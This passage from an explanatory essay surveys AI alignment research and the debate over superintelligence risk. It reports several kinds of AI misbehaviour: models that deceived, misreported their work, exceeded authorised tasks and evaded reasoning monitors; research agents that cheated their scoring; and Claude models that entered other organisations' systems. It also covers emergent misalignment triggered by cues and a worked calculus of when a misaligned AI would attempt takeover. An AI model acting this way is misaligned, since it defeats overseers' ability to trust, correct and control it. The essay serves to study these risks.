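In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Because the code was identical in the second case, the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned something about the assistant's apparent intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

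Research on the models' internal activity fits this explanation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Artificially strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a model trained on wrong answers give fewer. A model trained to predict human writing has to be able to imitate villains, and the narrow training seems to make it act more like one.

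Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most activated such patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause broad misconduct, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This is reassuring about ordinary web text, but less so about later stages of training, where developers use many question-and-answer examples.

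Training a model to do one thing also changed its behaviour in other ways, which surprised even researchers in the field. This matters to the argument about superintelligence because it supports the claim that developers can't yet predict what their training will instil. It doesn't show that models secretly pursue long-term goals. Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and say their test questions may not predict harm in practice.

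The measured rates should also be treated with caution. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and the standard measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only two of twelve open models. However, larger models tended to show it more strongly, which counts against the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve.

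### Repairs and what they leave behind

Several changes to training reduce or prevent the misconduct. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that, in most of the cases it examined, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept more than 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. When developers could not stop early because a company offered training only as a finished service, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, since in their experiments a model kept getting better at the task after the misconduct had begun. The two findings are compatible, because stopping early can still work if developers can accept losing the last few per cent of performance.

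*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct method, which removes a small set of internal directions from the network's activity throughout the narrow training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, and the answers became more coherent. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the overlap between these directions and those for ordinary assistant behaviour, which suggests that the method did not work simply by disrupting the assistant.

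Retraining can also reverse the damage. When OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o it had trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code, the rate of misaligned answers returned to 0 per cent after only 120 examples.

A model that scores zero on the standard questions may still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models that had passed these questions after such repairs. They asked the questions again with small cues from the harmful training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

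| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

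The cue can be unrelated to programming. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model behaved well on the ordinary questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues also examined inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it on request rather than by default. This kept misalignment scores low on the standard tests, but the instruction itself could then trigger broad misconduct. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. With the instruction present, 21.6 per cent of its answers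 to the unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misconduct.

The repairs do help. The 10,000 harmless examples cut the rate to less than half a per cent even with a cue, and Dubiński and colleagues consider all three repairs they tested potentially worthwhile. But the repairs could also give developers false confidence. Real training mixes a few bad examples into a great many good ones, much like the first row of the table, and a developer who used only standard tests would not know which cues to try.

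### Good behaviour that spreads

If bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task, good behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that put a model under pressure, for instance to overstate a scientific result, and rewarded it for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. These conversations made up a small part of an otherwise normal training run. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same computing power.

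The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in its training, including tests of deception and cheating to get a high score. It still improved on tests unrelated to health when the added conversations were only about health, and on health tests when the conversations left out health and science. The model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but it followed helpful instructions as readily as before.

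This is good evidence against the view that training can teach only the specific behaviour it rewards. It is also relevant to corrigibility, since openness to correction was one of the traits. But the tests measure behaviour, and a model that recognised them could score well for other reasons. A model with the beneficial training was also less affected by later training on bad medical advice, but the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so they could not tell how much the beneficial traits had contributed. OpenAI ran the experiments on its own models, and its researchers call the results an early proof of concept.

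### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Three months after those results, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, because of the model's behaviour in alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

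According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. But it could also carry on without asking and use outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance overcoming obstacles with staying within limits. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly produce both changes, although OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

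This is a more realistic example of the difficulty of holding values than a model that praises Nazis after odd training. Users presumably wanted the model to finish the work within the permission they had given and report honestly on it. A model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra can almost certainly explain what permission means, yet it still went beyond what users had allowed. The press reports don't say how often this happened, so it could have been rare, and nothing in them suggests gaining power was the model's goal.

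The decision also shows safeguards working, because tests detected the problem before release and OpenAI accepted a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it describes its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether he is right.

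## Whether control has to succeed at the first attempt

Engineers often make a technology safe by letting it fail and finding out why. Early pilots crashed, sometimes fatally, and others learned from the crashes how to build better aircraft. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could make a superintelligence safe in this way, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. According to Steven Adler's review of the book, they believe people could solve alignment by trial and error if they had enough tries, and they want humanity to build superintelligence once it has done so.

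### The argument and its comparisons

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers can safely test a method of control only on systems that are too weak to take over.
2. The method then has to work on a system that is strong enough to take over.
3. The two situations differ in ways that could make the method fail.
4. If it fails on the stronger system, nobody can repair the damage and try again.

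The method therefore has to work the first time it really matters, in conditions where nobody has tested it. Developers may have built and corrected hundreds of weaker systems by then, so "first" does not mean the first attempt at building AI. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe, a much lower standard than giving it perfect values.

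Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can only approximate the conditions a probe will meet on Mars, and some faults appear only after launch. But as Adler points out, a space agency that loses a probe can try again, at the cost of a few years' work and some hundreds of millions of dollars. Nuclear engineers have a narrow margin for error, but they know exactly how fast neutrons can multiply before a reaction runs out of control, whereas nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for any weakness, and with a superintelligence the opponent could be the system itself.

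Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, warns that such comparisons can mislead. Nuclear weapons, for instance, developed from lethal explosives, while current AI developed largely from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also objects to the book's analogy between training and natural selection, because engineers can pause training, test the results and change the process, which no one could do with evolution. Both objections are fair, but the four premises don't depend on these comparisons.

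### Before and after

The premise that the two situations differ is the most disputed. In a passage reproduced in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town and watching how he behaves. But the townspeople could beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. A weak AI system is in the same position as Bob in the town, which is also why a treacherous turn is possible.

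Developers could try to trick a system into believing it had a real chance to take over, but they would have to know that the fake opportunity affected the system the same way a real one would. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this requires a theory of how the system's mind works, and that the theory would get its first full test when the opportunity was real. The system might also have changed by then, or built successors that work differently inside.

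One participant in the discussion replied that a new environment doesn't always matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether a method of control survives the change depends on what made it work. If a system behaved well only because people could punish it, the method would fail once they no longer could. If training had given the system a lasting concern for people, a change in the balance of power need not affect it. But both systems would behave well while they were weak. The argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust tests of weak systems, but it does not show that methods which pass them will probably fail.

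Adler is far from certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but he thinks even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of extinction would be an outlandish risk to tolerate.

The premise that nobody could repair a failure is also disputed. Adler's example of an unrecoverable failure is a system that breaks out of its developers' computers and spreads across the internet, after which nobody can unplug it. He notes that the journalist Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophic risk, also expects an AI system to escape this way at some point and do significant damage, but doubts it could cause extinction. Koçak and colleagues found a similar disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

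Developers might hope to avoid the problem by detecting misconduct early and switching the system off before it could escape. Adler replies that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time, though he is torn because he feels that such schemes should add some safety. They can add safety if they fail independently: three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in a thousand. But if all three relied on the same monitoring software, a system that defeated the software would defeat all of them, and the chance of failure would return to one in ten.

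### Whether overseers will be weaker

The argument would be much weaker if people could tell whether a superintelligence was safe by examining it. A superintelligence would far exceed them even in the domains they would need to understand to judge its work. But an overseer less intelligent than a system can still have advantages over it. Developers can run a model thousands of times on the same question, control its inputs, inspect its internal activity, and stop it between steps.

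Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding the two numbers took a computer weeks. Kraus suggests that overseers could use cheap, fast language models to continuously review a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. These methods work best when a mistake leaves a recognisable trace. They help less in judging a ten-year economic plan or a proposed alignment method, because a bad one may look good for years.

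Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker overseers judge the work of more capable systems. In one method, called debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each system will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, a gap that in chess gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. Oversight could proceed in steps, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then became the next overseer. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0 per cent for detecting a flaw planted in computer code, and 9.4 per cent for a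 war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems. The games are simplified, so the figures do not predict how well oversight would work at a real company, but their spread suggests that success depends heavily on the type of task.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People can't practise supervising a superintelligence, because none exists. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a substitute in which a small language model supervises a larger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

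1. Train a small model on correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

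PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student gets 75 per cent. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 60 per cent and have a PGR of zero.

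A model trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperforms the weaker model. When Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This result relied on an added training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.

One explanation is that a large model has already learned the relevant abilities in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which ability to use. Random mistakes in the labels do little harm. If a supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the student sees a hundred similar questions with the same correct answer, most of the labels will be right about 97 per cent of the time. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the supervisor always accepts a certain kind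 of persuasive but false argument, more labels will only reinforce that error in the student. Burns and colleagues therefore studied how much students imitate their supervisors' errors.

Later research has found limits that matter for superintelligence. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, in a test on images, students recovered a large share of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling, but that the share fell steadily as the supervisor lagged further behind. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It also finds that the supervisor's quality limits the student, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. Using overseers only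 slightly weaker than the system they supervise would keep the gap small at each step, but errors could build up over many steps.

Calculating the PGR requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the student, and larger experiments won't change that. When people supervise a system on questions that only the system can answer, they won't have those answers, so they won't know how much of the gap they have closed. These experiments also don't normally include a student that is trying to mislead its supervisor.

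### Automated alignment research

If overseers are too weak, AI might help improve the methods they use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which agents looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a workspace, access to a server that scored their results, and a deliberately vague starting idea. They shared findings in a forum and otherwise worked on their own.

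The human researchers' best method had a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. In the example with a supervisor at 60 per cent and a ceiling of 90, the student would score about 67 per cent with the humans' method and about 89 with the agents'. But according to The Decoder, the gains on the test problem vanished in production, where Anthropic would have used the agents' method. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes raised their scores by cheating in ways nobody had anticipated. It concludes that automated research is already practical when a program can grade the outcome, and that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that the agents can't exploit.

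An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, gave Claude the broader task of reducing ten kinds of misconduct in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with prompts designed to get around safety training. For each kind, Claude found a fix that improved the relevant test scores without making the model less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests Claude had not used to develop them, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

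Anthropic measures how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one each method closes. For deception, Claude's method closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers' method closed 20 per cent. A model that began at 60 out of 100 for honesty would therefore rise to 94 with Claude's method and to 68 with the human one.

These results are stronger than those from April because the improvements carried over to new tests and larger models. However, someone had already identified each of the ten failures and written a test for it. A system that could take over might fail in a way nobody had thought to test, and it might be far more than 4.7 times larger than the models used to develop the fix. A repaired model may still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue, as with emergent misalignment.

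In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object to the whole plan of having AI solve alignment. They argue that this requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence than people have now, and that an AI able to supply it would be intelligent enough to be strategic and deceptive. People couldn't reliably tell its correct proposals from its traps. Developers could keep asking for new proposals until one had no visible flaws, but this might only select for flaws they couldn't see.

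Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas about alignment but safe enough to consult. The August study supports his view when the work is narrow repairs to known problems. It doesn't show whether he is also right about the deeper research that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because no benchmark can score a proposal for aligning a superintelligence.

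### The gradualist objection

Many critics accept that AI may eventually be strong enough to take over, but deny that developers will suddenly face untested conditions. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and the first that could cause an irreversible disaster. If there is no such divide, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next safer. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that people should expect a series of large changes as AI advances, rather than a single step when it reaches human level.

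An alignment researcher in the online discussion gave a gradualist version of the story about Bob, in which there will be many Bobs, each more capable than the last and each with a real job. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and another might run a town or a province. The researcher thought it very unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until one became dictator of the world, and more likely that people would see larger and larger failures and not learn from them, so that they "had many shots and missed them all".

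Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders answered that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures people can learn from and failures they can't survive. Both sides could be right. The chance that an AI system could successfully take over might rise smoothly over many generations of systems while their behaviour changed abruptly, because whether a system attempts a takeover depends on what it would gain by waiting.

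Suppose a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It will attempt a takeover as soon as the chance of success passes 20 per cent. Most attempts near that threshold would fail, so people would probably get a warning. If the system values cooperation at 90 instead, it will wait until the chance passes 90 per cent, and its first attempt will probably succeed.

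One reason for a system to cooperate is that it may get a better chance to take over later. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon, perhaps with a model that has different goals, has less reason to wait. One participant in the discussion thought this might lead a system to try to take over even with a 10 per cent chance of success. But a system that considered a takeover by its successors just as good could wait. Frequent replacement can therefore provide warnings, but not if different generations share goals and cooperate. This reasoning also applies only to systems that plan carefully, and clumsier ones would probably reveal themselves earlier.

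The risk of failure also accumulates when each generation of models checks the next. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such failure over twenty generations is about 18 per cent. A dangerous model that passed could then approve others like it. People can lower this risk by learning from mistakes and keeping older, well-tested models as additional checkers, though the older models would fall further behind the newest systems.

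Recent experience gives both sides some support. In *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, its review of the cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted limits. The company discovered a failure, survived it and improved its methods, as gradualists expect. But the tests meant to find the failure missed it, and discovering such a failure later might be too late with a much stronger system.

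### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there has to be a single powerful system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which AI provides many services, such as designing proteins, translating documents and writing software. Each service would have a defined task and limited time and resources. Together they could do anything people wanted from a superintelligence, including the research needed to create new services, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

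If AI developed this way, the premises about a strong system's goals would apply to much less of it. A translation service that ends when the document is finished has little reason to resist shutdown. People could also test each service separately, replace the faulty ones, and have several independent services check the same result.

However, customers often want AI that acts more independently. A company that has to coordinate fifty services may prefer a single agent that manages them, remembers what happened last month and acts without waiting for permission. Companies have moved quickly toward such agents. Yudkowsky and Soares quote LeCun as saying in 2023 that developers would not give agency to the current type of AI or let it do whatever it wanted on the internet, and they point out that developers have since released many agents.

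A collection of services could also become dangerous as a whole. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI systems as one route to superintelligence, so a collection of narrow systems could still become superintelligent. Drexler's model is best seen as a design that people could choose, and it is mainly useful to the debate for showing that superhuman performance in every domain doesn't require a superhuman agent.

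### Losing control without a takeover

The gradualist objection assumes that slow change gives people time to notice problems and correct them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control through slow change, even if no AI system attempts a takeover. In its account, the economy, culture and the state respond to people's wishes partly because they need people's participation. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the incentive to serve people weakens.

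Each step could look reasonable. A company that replaces its managers with AI may make better products, and a ministry that lets AI draft its policies may make fewer mistakes. Competitors then have to do the same or fall behind. By the end, every AI system might have done exactly what its owner asked, yet people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

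Chin and colleagues point out that writers on the subject rarely define control. Most discuss losing control of AI, but people ultimately care about getting things such as food, shelter and friendship. They therefore define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and a lottery winner didn't control winning, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. Control also depends on which person or group is meant and at what level, so a company's directors may lose control of one department while still controlling the company.

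Control in this sense has four requirements, and current AI can already weaken each of them.

| Requirement | What it means | How AI can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | People can choose their goals and change them | Recommendation systems lead some users towards extremist aims |
| A control loop | People can see what is happening, decide what to do and act on it | Decision-making skills decline after long reliance on AI |
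| Requisite variety | People have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle |
| Goal alignment | The parts of an organisation work towards compatible goals | An airline's chatbot offers discounts that company policy forbids |

In the courtroom example, people could lose control without AI gaining any. The volume of fake evidence could be enough to stop courts from working properly, even if no AI system aims to gain power over them. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that such losses have long been possible.

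The definition is useful because it is based on what people can still do, but it covers events of very different seriousness. An airline can correct its chatbot in an afternoon, but the argument about superintelligence concerns a permanent loss for all of humanity. To connect the two, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that small losses would accumulate and become impossible to reverse. This is plausible if the people who could reverse them came to depend on AI for income, information and political influence. It is less plausible if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because voters and governments would still have power when the effects became obvious. Slow change could then help, provided people recognised the loss while they could still respond.

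### What could change each side's mind

One participant in the online discussion said that either of two results would make the optimists' case more plausible, though neither would settle it. The first was a failure rate close to zero on safety tests within the models' abilities, with models almost never lying in their written reasoning, deleting a user's code or answering a request they should have refused. The second was a complete explanation of the workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. Another participant warned against treating a falling failure rate as progress, because developers might only be removing the failures they could see.

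For a more informative test, developers could use current models to forecast how often the next generation will deceive users or exceed its permissions, and outside evaluators could compare these published forecasts with the results. If the forecasts stayed accurate through several large jumps in ability, Yudkowsky and Soares would have less reason to expect methods to fail without warning. Weak-to-strong experiments could add to this evidence if students kept recovering most of the gap as their supervisors fell further behind.

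The alignment researcher expects models' tendency towards covert misconduct to change gradually between generations, and so to become visible long before superintelligence. Evidence against this view would include a method that worked on several generations of models and then failed abruptly, a model with an excellent record that had been concealing a goal, or models that were cooperating with their successors. The researcher accepts that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from today's, which would make lessons from current models less useful, but thinks superintelligence would then also be further away.

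Experiments on weaker systems cannot directly test the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, in which a system behaves well until it can take over. Good results could still lower the probability of that case, for instance if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal activity and confirmed their readings in many experiments.

Gradual disempowerment is easier to observe because it should leave traces in ordinary statistics. Evidence would include people's share of income, the number of important decisions that officials can still overturn, and how often they do so. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing estimates of human disempowerment. If people kept their share of income and influence as AI took over more work, or regularly took back tasks they had handed over, the forecast would look much weaker. If governments and companies tried to take tasks back and found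 that they no longer could, those who expect institutions to adapt would have reason to change their minds.
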